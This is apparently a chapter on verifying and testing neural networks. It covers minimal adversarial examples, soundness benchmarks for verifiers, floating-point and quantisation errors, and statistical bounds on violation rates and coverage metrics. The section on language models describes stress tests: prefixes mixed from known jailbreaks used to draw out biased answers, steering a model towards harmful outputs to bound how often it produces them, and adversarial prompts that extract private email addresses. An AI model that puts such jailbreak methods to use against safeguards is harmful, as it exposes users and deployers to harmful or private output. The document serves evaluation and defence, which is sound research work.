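An exact verifier can determine how much the best violation found by a search could be improved, which the search itself does not show. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses Reluplex to find the smallest change that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label. The method starts from the adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and repeatedly uses Reluplex to check whether a closer one exists, halving the range of possible distances each time until it is narrower than 0.001.

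The example network shows how an attack can miss the closest violation. Let each input change by at most d from (4, 0). The output at this point depends only on x1, so a gradient attack increases x1 alone and flips the decision just beyond (5, 0), where d = 1. A verifier finds that no violation exists at d = 0.5 or d = 0.75. At d = 0.875, it finds one at (4.875, 0.875), where the output is −0.0125. Repeatedly halving the remaining interval leads to d = 6/7, or about 0.857, so the closest violation is 14% closer than the one the attack found. The attack missed it because x2 affects the output only after neuron 2 has switched off, so the gradient at (4, 0) has no x2 component.

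Carlini and colleagues used a network with 72 hidden neurons that classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly. They took ten images and the nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 cases. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the network trained with PGD adversarial examples. These are the averages for the largest change to any pixel, over the cases Reluplex finished:

| Network | Cases finished | Attack's distance | Smallest distance | Average improvement |
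|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

An attack within 12% of the optimum is good enough for most purposes, but in many individual cases the best adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. This happened because, as in the example network, the gradient initially led away from the best solution. Restarting from random points did not help much. The ordinary network's average also comes from fewer than half of its cases, probably the easier ones. Over all 90 cases, the attack's average distance was 0.063, so Reluplex tended to finish on those where the distance was short.

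The experiment also tested whether adversarial training makes a network more robust or only harder for known attacks to fool, which attacks alone cannot determine. In the 35 cases Reluplex finished for both networks, the smallest distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. At least for those images, the training had made the network more robust against any possible attack.

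In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every problem in the sentence benchmark, whose networks have 128 hidden neurons each, so the true number of violations is known. SuperSimple's PGD attack found every violation. On networks like these, a failed attack is strong evidence, though not proof, that no violation exists.

That evidence does not apply to every network. Developers can train a network so that attacks fail, and the next benchmark contains networks deliberately trained this way. PyFair's miss on the credit network GC4 is another reason for caution, in this case about fairness testing.

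### Using violations to grade a verifier

Search can also expose errors in proofs, because a single valid violation refutes an UNSAT answer. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains from answering only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that answered SAT to justify its answer, and it wins if running the network on its input confirms the violation.

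This works only if some tool finds a violation. The 2023 competition included vision transformers for which no tool found any. Marabou reported that it had proved every property, and this looked like a success because no violation contradicted it. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* was a response to this case. Its creators chose random inputs with random labels, and for half of them they picked a nearby point to serve as a planted violation. They then trained each network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin and to classify everything around them correctly. These two aims conflict, and training against each new attack tended to undo the training against earlier ones, so the creators kept the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. They then ran PGD from 1,000 starting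 points with 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, and kept only the planted violations that both attacks had missed. This left 206 violations in 26 networks. The creators measured the violations' distance from the decision boundary in two of the networks, and it was less than 0.001 on average.

An UNSAT answer on any of these 206 problems is an error. The verifiers made the following number:

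| Verifier | False UNSAT answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh neurons, vision transformers |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

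The two tools with no errors could not process the vision transformers, so they faced fewer problems.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it did not, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Anyone who had compared the two tools would have seen them agree and might have taken that as confirmation, so agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

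Planted violations catch false UNSAT answers. To catch false SAT answers, a tester needs problems that are certain to have no violation, and Troxell and colleagues built 225 of them in May 2026. One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons that receive the same number s but have different biases, b and c, with b greater than c. The difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

can never be negative, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The score of the correct label is an average of such differences plus a positive constant, and all other labels score 0, so the correct label always wins. The proof takes a line, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately can't find it. With s between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is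 0.

Another construction computes the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, much as Carlini and colleagues did but with mixed-integer programming, and then sets the permitted change just below it. These are the results for all 225 problems:

| Verifier | UNSAT (correct) | SAT (wrong) | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
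| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerance. Several tools reported a violation when the permitted change was 0.999 times the exact distance, presumably because they count an input that nearly breaks the property as a violation.

A more serious error appeared when they set the permitted change slightly above the exact distance, so that a violation did exist. For a network with three labels, where label 1 is correct, a violation means that label 2 or label 3 beats label 1. One popular verifier checked the two cases in turn but returned only the second result. If label 2 could win and label 3 could not, it wrongly returned UNSAT. This was an ordinary programming mistake, and the mathematics of the bounds was correct. The developers have fixed it.

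Some labels in this test set are less certain than others. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues ran a numerical search from 50 starting points and found no violation, which doesn't prove that none exists. α,β-CROWN has since proved that 16 of the 22 have no violation, but the labels of the other six are still supported only by the search.

Some tools also check themselves for errors of this kind. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within its computed bounds. If a verifier computes an upper bound of 9 for a neuron and a run produces 10, there is a bug, even if the final answer is right. The check takes little compute, but it catches only errors that the samples reveal. A more thorough remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require any tool that answers UNSAT to supply a proof that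 a separate program can check.

### The network in the proof and the network in use

Even a flawless proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because computers round every result.

Neuron splitting proved that every decision of the example network is positive in the region with x1 between 0 and 5 and x2 between −5/6 and 5/6. But when the network runs with 32-bit floating-point numbers, its decision for the input (5, 0.5), which is in that region, is negative. The hidden values are 8 and 2. The weight 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the computer stores a number about 0.0000000015 too large. It subtracts 0.8 from 1, then 0.2, and gets about −0.000000015 instead of 0. For (5, −0.5), the hidden values are 2 and 8, so the computer subtracts 0.2 first. The rounding errors then cancel, and the result is exactly 0, which counts as a positive decision.

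The rounding also creates a discriminatory instance. The input (4, 0.5) gives 0.2, and changing only x1 to 5 now flips the decision, although the proof correctly rules out such pairs in exact arithmetic.

Differences this small decided places in the 2025 competition. The organisers discovered that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once by the strict rule and once accepting violations that missed by up to 0.000001:

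| Tool | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, with tolerance | UNSAT answers no longer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column accounts for the whole increase in every row, so all the additional errors were UNSAT answers that a near-violation overturned. NNV's score fell from 796.4 to 697.3, and it lost fifth place under the alternative scoring. But these answers were not necessarily wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, because a property can be true as written but false once the limits are relaxed. A proof and a "violation" can then both be correct.

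For 2026, the organisers changed the rule so that an input must meet the precondition exactly, and they run it through one fixed version of the software that executes the network. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the violation counts and can refute another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its 10 points, but no other tool loses points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is right so close to a boundary.

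PyRAT handles the problem inside the verifier by computing bounds that allow for floating-point rounding, but in the 2026 version this guarantee holds only on a CPU, not a GPU. Tools without such a guarantee leave room for an attacker. Troxell and colleagues cite 2020 work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard on exploiting verified networks through floating-point error.

Quantisation causes much larger differences. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a small device, and the rounded weights define a new network. Suppose a coarse format allows only multiples of 1/8. The weights 1 and 6 in the example network stay the same, but 0.1 becomes 0.125. With x1 between 0 and 3, the original network's output never goes below 0.1, and the network is fair. In the quantised version, (3, 1) gives 1 − 0.125·9 = −0.125, while (0, 1) gives 1 − 0.125·6 = 0.25.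 The two inputs differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions.

A finer format would have kept the network fair. In steps of 1/128, the nearest value to 0.1 is about 0.1016, and the lowest output is still 0.086. The hidden values never add up to more than 9 in this region, so any weight up to 1/9 keeps every decision positive. In a larger network, rounding affects every layer and there is no such simple limit, so a developer has to verify the network with its quantised weights. Alternatively, a two-network query in VNN-LIB 2.0 could be used to check directly whether the original and quantised networks ever disagree.

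## Estimating how often violations occur

When a network is too large to verify and a search finds no violations, a tester can still estimate how common violations are just by running the network on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The result is a bound on the probability of a violation, for example "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of inputs from this distribution violate the property". This doesn't rule out violations, but the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the network's size.

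The bound is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution from which inputs are drawn. Every input to the example network is a discriminatory instance, but if a tester draws x2 and two values of x1 uniformly at random, the two decisions differ in only 17/36 of cases, or about 47%. If x1 is limited to values from 0 to 3, the decisions never differ.

FairQuant's percentages also assume a distribution, because they weight equal parts of the input space equally, but they come from proofs and so need no confidence level. For models made of decision trees, Zhao and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on this kind of percentage, and the user can stop the calculation at any time. For large neural networks, random sampling is usually the only option.

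### The sequential test in SOCRATES

Besides its optimiser, SOCRATES has an engine based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The engine draws one input at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

Let p be the probability that a random input satisfies the property. The user chooses a target θ and a margin δ, and the test decides between two hypotheses:

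- H0: p is at least θ + δ.
- H1: p is at most θ − δ.

The user also sets two error rates. α is the chance of rejecting a network for which H0 is true, and β is the chance of accepting one for which H1 is true. Pham and colleagues use θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005 and α = β = 0.05, so the test has to distinguish p = 0.955 from p = 0.945.

The test tracks the ratio of how likely the results so far would be if p were 0.945 to how likely they would be if p were 0.955. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.945/0.955, or about 0.9895, and each failure multiplies it by 0.055/0.045, or about 1.222. The test accepts H0 when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.0526 and accepts H1 when it rises to (1 − β)/α = 19.

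If every input passes, the number of samples needed is

ln(19) / ln(0.955/0.945) = 2.9444 / 0.010526 = 279.7

so 280 passes in a row are enough. A failure adds ln(1.222) = 0.2007 to the logarithm of the ratio, and cancelling that takes 0.2007/0.010526, or about 19, more passes. The same calculation for the three targets that Pham and colleagues tried gives:

| Target θ | Passes in a row to accept | Extra passes per failure | Failures in a row to reject |
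|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 265 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 280 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 292 | 109 | 3 |

A stricter target hardly changes the number of passes needed when nothing fails, because δ stays the same, but it greatly increases the number of extra passes needed for each failure.

Pham and colleagues say acceptance shows that p is at least 0.955, which is a little too strong. The error rate β limits only the chance of accepting a network whose p is 0.945 or less. If p is 0.95, between the two hypotheses, the test accepts about half the time.

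A run with no failures supports a stronger conclusion than the sequential test gives. If a tester had decided in advance to draw exactly 280 inputs and all of them passed, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1.1%. The sequential test needs so many passes because pass rates of 0.945 and 0.955 are hard to tell apart.

### An accepted property with a known violation

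Pham and colleagues illustrate the test on an ACAS Xu network with property 2, the rule about a distant, much slower aircraft. They drew each input number at random from its permitted range. After 300 samples and less than a second, the test accepted that the property holds with a probability of at least 0.955. Their search engine then took less than a second to find an input that violates it.

The two results are compatible because a single violation makes the property false, while the test estimates what fraction of the input region violates it. If 1% of the region violates the property, the property is false and p is 0.99.

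The sampler had probably drawn a violation itself. The test would have stopped after 280 samples with no failures, 300 with one, or 320 with two, so exactly one input failed unless the reported 300 is a rounded figure. A search would have stopped at that input and reported it, but the sequential test only counts failures, so it continued. Saving each failing input and reporting it alongside the estimate would take almost no extra work.

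Pham and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks, and the search found violations in 28. The sequential test accepted all 36 at θ = 0.95 but rejected 22 at θ = 0.99, which suggests violation rates between about 0.5% and 5.5% in those 22.

Even 99% is a low standard for collision avoidance. Pham and colleagues point out that the user can set θ as close to 1 as they like, but δ must then shrink too, because θ + δ must stay below 1. With θ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.00005, the test needs about 29,400 passes in a row, which is still feasible for a small network that runs in well under a millisecond.

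### Where sampling beats search

Pham and colleagues ran both engines on the same 2,494 tasks. Sampling took less than 44 minutes at each target, compared with 1 hour and 49 minutes for the search. These are some of the results:

| Tasks | Number | Violations found by search | Rejected by sampling, θ = 0.90 | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 36 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
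| One MNIST network, robustness | 99 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All CIFAR networks, robustness | 283 | 281 | 40 | 47 | 60 |
| Bank marketing, fairness | 99 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Census income, fairness | 86 | 24 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Credit, fairness | 100 | 44 | 36 | 44 | 49 |
| All 2,494 tasks | 2,494 | 1,002 | 126 | 153 | 214 |

On the MNIST network, the search found violations in 89 of 99 tasks, while sampling accepted all 99 even at the strictest target. On the census fairness tasks, the search found violations in 24 of 86, and sampling rejected 41. Sampling rejects a task only when it finds actual failures, so at least 41 of the census tasks contain violations.

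The MNIST result illustrates the earlier point that random changes to pixels mostly cancel out. For a neuron with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and weights of equal size m, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the most effective direction shifts the weighted sum by 78.4·m, while random changes between −0.1 and 0.1 typically shift it by about 1.6·m. The chance that random changes produce even a tenth of the largest shift is less than one in a million.

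With a single input, nothing can cancel out, and the same chance is 45%. Pham and colleagues don't explain the reversal on the fairness tasks, but this is probably the main reason. Each fairness task varies only the protected attributes of one record. These attributes have few possible values, so a combination that flips the decision makes up a sizeable share of the draws.

A gradient search can miss the same violation if it gets stuck at a local optimum or on a flat stretch of the loss.

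A low violation rate is less reassuring against an attacker, who searches for a pattern of pixels that causes a violation and may find one even if random noise almost never does. Loan applicants don't choose their records to expose a flaw in the network, so the rate is a better guide to how many of them the flaw would affect, provided the tester's random records resemble real applicants.

### Confidence intervals for language models

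A language model has billions of weights, far more than the largest network in the verification competition. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why ordinary verifiers can't handle such models: they don't scale, their bounds become too loose on large networks, and they need access to weights that many companies keep private. Some failures are also inevitable when the input can be any text, so a yes-or-no answer would nearly always be "violated". A tester can instead estimate the probability of a violation, using only the model's answers.

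Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this to bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. Their tool, LLMCert-B, uses sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They made 250 sets from BOLD, a dataset of unfinished sentences about professions, with a man as the subject of one prompt and a woman as the subject of the other. They made another 48 from a dataset of stereotypes to compare Black and white people.

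For each set, LLMCert-B produces a certificate as follows:

1. Draw a random prefix and put the same prefix in front of every prompt in the set.
2. Send each prompt to the model separately.
3. Use an automatic bias detector to decide whether the answers treat the groups differently.
4. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes and count the unbiased results.
5. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

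The prefixes came from three distributions. The first consists of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The second consists of mixtures of known jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training, with some tokens changed at random. The third consists of a jailbreak's internal numerical representation with noise added, which is possible only with open models.

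The interval in the last step is a Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the success probability that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as good as the observed one, and its upper end is the probability that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as bad. If all n results are successes, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is 0.025^(1/n). For n = 50 the lower end is 0.929, so the best certificate that 50 samples can give is 93% to 100%. A model that gave biased answers 1% of the time would have a 60% chance of getting this certificate.

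The table shows results for the profession prompts. The last two columns give the average lower and upper bounds over the 250 sets:

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Bounds, random tokens | Bounds, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
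| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones. But they do show that testing over a distribution of prompts can reveal bias that a fixed test misses. GPT-4 looked almost free of bias both without a prefix and with the original jailbreak, but its average upper bound over the mixtures was only 96%.

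Each certificate covers one set of prompts, one prefix distribution, one detector and one model. It gives no estimate for other questions, or for the prefixes that real users or attackers would choose. The 95% confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so up to about 12 of a model's 250 intervals could be expected to miss the true value.

The detector is a bigger weakness, because it agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases. The interval bounds the probability that the detector reports no bias, so drawing more samples wouldn't correct the detector's errors. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that several models often scored well by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased.

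A difference between two answers may also not come from the demographic word, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. A tester could measure this variation by sending each prompt twice and recording how often the detector flags the pair of answers. If it flagged 5% of pairs from identical prompts, a rate of 6% for prompts that mention different groups would be weak evidence of bias.

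What counts as bias remains uncertain even when humans grade the answers. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) had human graders compare answers to pairs of medical questions that differed in the patient's identity. The overall bias rate was 26%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 31%, but rates differed significantly between graders.

Lumos is a programming language that generalises this kind of study. Developers use it to describe a distribution of prompts, and its programs draw the independent samples that the intervals require. One Lumos test used driving scenes to evaluate Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. For right turns in the rain, the probability of a safe response was at most 10%.

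Another test used a verifier called Beaver to prove bounds on the chance of a violation across all the answers a model might generate to a given prompt, so only the prompts were sampled. With 95% confidence, the language model Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address on prompts drawn from an adversarial distribution.

### When failures are too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, a few thousand samples will probably contain none, and the lower bound on its probability is then zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* when estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They saw no harmful answers at one setting of the model's randomness and four at a higher setting, where the bounds jumped each time one appeared.

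Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound by steering the model towards harmful answers, then calculating how likely the unsteered model is to give each one. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if a harmful answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model produces it on average once in a thousand attempts. The sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers found can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search was crude.

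This lower bound holds with certainty, but computing it requires access to the token probabilities and a reliable way to recognise harmful text. The search can't give an upper bound, because it may have missed some harmful answers. With plain sampling, n harmless answers in a row give an upper bound of about 3.7/n at the 95% confidence level used above. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3.7 million answers, all harmless.

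### Conformal bounds in NNV

The statistical method that NNV uses for some large networks is based on conformal inference, which turns the errors measured on a random sample into a limit that most new errors will respect. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw random inputs from the permitted region and use them to build a simpler stand-in for the network.
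2. Compute a range that is guaranteed to contain all of the stand-in's outputs.
3. Draw a fresh set of calibration inputs and measure how far the stand-in's outputs are from the network's.
4. Widen the range by one of the largest of these errors.
5. Check whether the widened range contains a violation. If it doesn't, return UNSAT.

MLCheck also verifies a stand-in, but it has no equivalent of the calibration step, which provides a statistical guarantee by measuring how much the stand-in differs from the real network.

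The guarantee has two levels. Coverage is the share of random inputs whose outputs fall within the widened range. Confidence is the probability that the calibration sample produces a range with at least that coverage. Hashemi and colleagues use 8,000 calibration inputs and take the second-largest error as the limit, which gives a coverage of 99.9% with a confidence of 99.7%. The limit is too low only if at most one of the 8,000 inputs is among the 0.1% of all inputs with the largest errors. On average, eight would be, and the chance of one or none is about 0.3%.

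Such a range can leave out rare violations, as a simplified version of the method shows on the example network with x1 between 0 and 3. This version omits the stand-in, draws 8,000 random inputs and uses the second-lowest output as the lower limit. That limit will typically be about 0.109, while the true minimum is 0.1. If a positive decision required an output of at least 0.105 instead of 0, about one input in 14,400 would get a negative decision, but the method would return UNSAT about 89% of the time. Its guarantee would still be correct, because one in 14,400 is well below the 0.1% that it allows.

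Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, on three properties chosen at random from the 72 in an earlier competition benchmark. Each property allows pixel changes of up to 1/255. With 9,230 calibration inputs per property, for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence, NNV returned UNSAT for all three in 111 to 132 seconds each. They state that the computed range may omit some outputs, but UNSAT is also the label for a proof, so anyone who reads only the label could easily mistake this result for one.

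The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an input and on the size of its output, rather than on the number of unstable neurons. Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to networks that label every pixel of an image. A network for lung X-rays with 14.8 million parameters took 5.6 minutes on average. A network for street scenes took 18.3 minutes, although it has only 12.5 million parameters. It probably took longer because its images are larger and it chooses among more labels for each pixel.

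These guarantees also concern random inputs, so they have the same weakness against an attacker as the sequential test.

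## Coverage measures and what they say about faults

Besides the conformal coverage described above, testing and verification tools use the word "coverage" for three other quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | Internal states that the tests have exercised | The tests have produced every state on a chosen list |
| Path coverage | Combinations of neuron states that a search has explored | The search has visited or ruled out every combination |
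| Decided share | Parts of the input space with a SAT or UNSAT answer | The verifier has settled the question everywhere |

Two tests on the example network show that coverage measures can give very different results. The input (1, 0.5) gives the hidden neurons the values 4 and 0, and (1, −0.5) gives them 0 and 4. Together, the tests activate both neurons, so the simplest structural measure is 100%. They follow two of the network's four combinations of neuron states, so path coverage is 50%. The decided share is zero, because running the network on two inputs proves nothing about the inputs around them.

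The network outputs 0.6, a positive decision, on both tests. A tester who stopped at full structural coverage would therefore report no problem, even though every input to the network is a discriminatory instance.

### Measures that count neuron states

The simplest structural measure is neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced in 2017:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose value exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

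The tester chooses the threshold t. With t = 0, the two tests above cover both neurons, and with t = 5 they cover neither.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, define several finer measures. The first two below rely on the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes on the training data:

- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches.
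- Neuron boundary coverage counts the neurons that some test pushes above their recorded range, and those that some test pushes below it.
- Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Suppose the training data for the example network spans the whole input range, so each hidden neuron's recorded range is 0 to 14, and let k be 7. The two tests reach two of the seven sections for each neuron, a coverage of 29%. The top section requires a hidden value of at least 12, which lowers the output to −0.2 or below. A tester who required full k-multisection coverage would therefore have seen some negative decisions. If the training data stopped at x1 = 3, however, the recorded range would be 0 to 9, and the tests could reach every section without producing a negative decision.

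Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from testing high-integrity software, where it requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. The version for neural networks treats the neurons in one layer as conditions and those in the next layer as decisions. For each pair of condition and decision neurons, the test set needs two inputs between which both neurons change but no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does. In the "sign-sign" variant, a change means switching between active and inactive. The other variants accept a change in value for one or both neurons.

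If the output counts as the next layer, three tests give the example network full sign-sign coverage:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Active | Active | 0.2 |
| (4.5, 1) | Active | Inactive | −0.05 |
| (4.5, −1) | Inactive | Active | −0.05 |

Unlike neuron coverage, this criterion requires tests on both sides of the decision boundary. The three inputs still don't expose any discrimination, because no two of them differ only in x1.

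Usman and colleagues measured standard test sets by all of these criteria. LeNet-1 recognises handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.65% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.81% | 13.99% | 52.94% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0% | 98.75% | 62.35% |
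| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.23% | 71.16% | 43.54% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.87% | 5.55% | 2.01% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 5.77% | 24.66% | 27.60% |
| MC/DC, value-value | 100% | 99.63% | 46.88% |

The same 10,000 digit images cover from under 1% to 100% of LeNet-1, depending on the coverage criterion and its settings, so a coverage figure means little without them. The ranking of networks also depends on the settings. ResNet20 has higher coverage than TinyTaxiNet at a threshold of 0 but much lower coverage at 0.75.

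### Measures that compare tests with data

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test's neuron values are compared with those the training inputs produce, using either an estimated likelihood or a distance. In the example network, if the training input nearest to the test (6, 0) were (4, 0), the hidden values would be (6, 6) for the test and (4, 4) for the training input, which are about 2.8 apart. The score has no natural maximum, so surprise coverage sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into buckets, and counts how many buckets contain at least one test's score.

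Input distribution coverage measures how many combinations of feature values a test set includes. The features come from a variational autoencoder, a separate network that compresses each input into a short list of features, so the measure doesn't use the tested network. For example, if two features of a handwritten digit were its slant and stroke thickness, each with three levels, there would be nine combinations of the two, and a test set that included six would cover 67%.

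### Neural Coverage and its critics

Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that thresholds and sections throw away information, because a neuron's value is continuous and neurons in a layer act together. They proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which needs no such settings. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|, summed over all pairs of neurons i and j

cov(i, j) is the covariance of the two neurons' values over the test set. It is large in magnitude when both neurons vary a lot, either together or in opposition, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

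In the example network, the tests (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) give each hidden neuron a variance of 4 and the pair a covariance of −4, so the layer's NLC is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. Adding the test (6, 0), the first with a negative decision, raises the variances to 6.22 but shrinks the covariance in magnitude to 0.89. NLC falls to 3.56, so the test set scores worse even though the added test is the most informative one.

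*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind FairQuant, objects that adding tests can lower a coverage measure based on variance. In its example with one neuron, two tests with the values +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more, with +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. Adding a test never lowers coverage in ordinary software testing, and it never lowers neuron coverage or k-multisection coverage either.

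Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and updated the score only when a test raised it. That makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then, with +10 and −10, to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it rises to 100 and the tool discards the other two. Kim and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice by shuffling each test set 20 times. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest score as a share of the highest:

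| Test images | Network | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet_V2 | 0.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 1.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16_BN | 4.22% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 7.46% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet_V2 | 8.74% |
| ImageNet | VGG16_BN | 10.42% |

A change of 10% could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Because it sums values that differ greatly in size between layers, one layer can dominate the total. In these networks, the last layer contributed more than 89%.

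Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the neuron values fill. They acknowledge that this would not solve the problems of falling scores and a missing maximum. It would also create a new problem, because the determinant is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. A layer of 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 tests to score above zero, and a single neuron that never activates would keep the score at zero however many tests were added.

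NLC may still be useful for generating tests. Kim and colleagues consider Yuan and colleagues' experiment on that use well designed, and the lack of a maximum score matters less when the aim is to raise the score.

### Does higher coverage go with more faults?

All these measures are linked to safety by the idea that tests which exercise more of a network are more likely to expose its errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on such methods, describes this as their underlying assumption. Several groups have tested this assumption.

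In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the coverage and robustness of 100 image networks. They trained 25 networks, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack to produce the other 75. They measured coverage on the standard test images and robustness by CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image must change before the label can flip. They compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both measures rank every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders.

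For neuron coverage, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. A τ of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Only one criterion, which counts neurons whose activations exceed their recorded range, correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

All the networks were tested on the same images, so these figures compare networks rather than test sets. They are most relevant to Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers could choose between models for the same task by picking the one with higher coverage on most measures. Among Dong and colleagues' networks, choosing by neuron coverage would have tended to favour the less robust ones.

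The second part of the study comes closer to testing the usual claim. Dong and colleagues added the adversarial examples to the test set, recorded how much coverage rose, and compared this with the change in robustness after retraining. Larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness. The only significant correlation, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, was negative.

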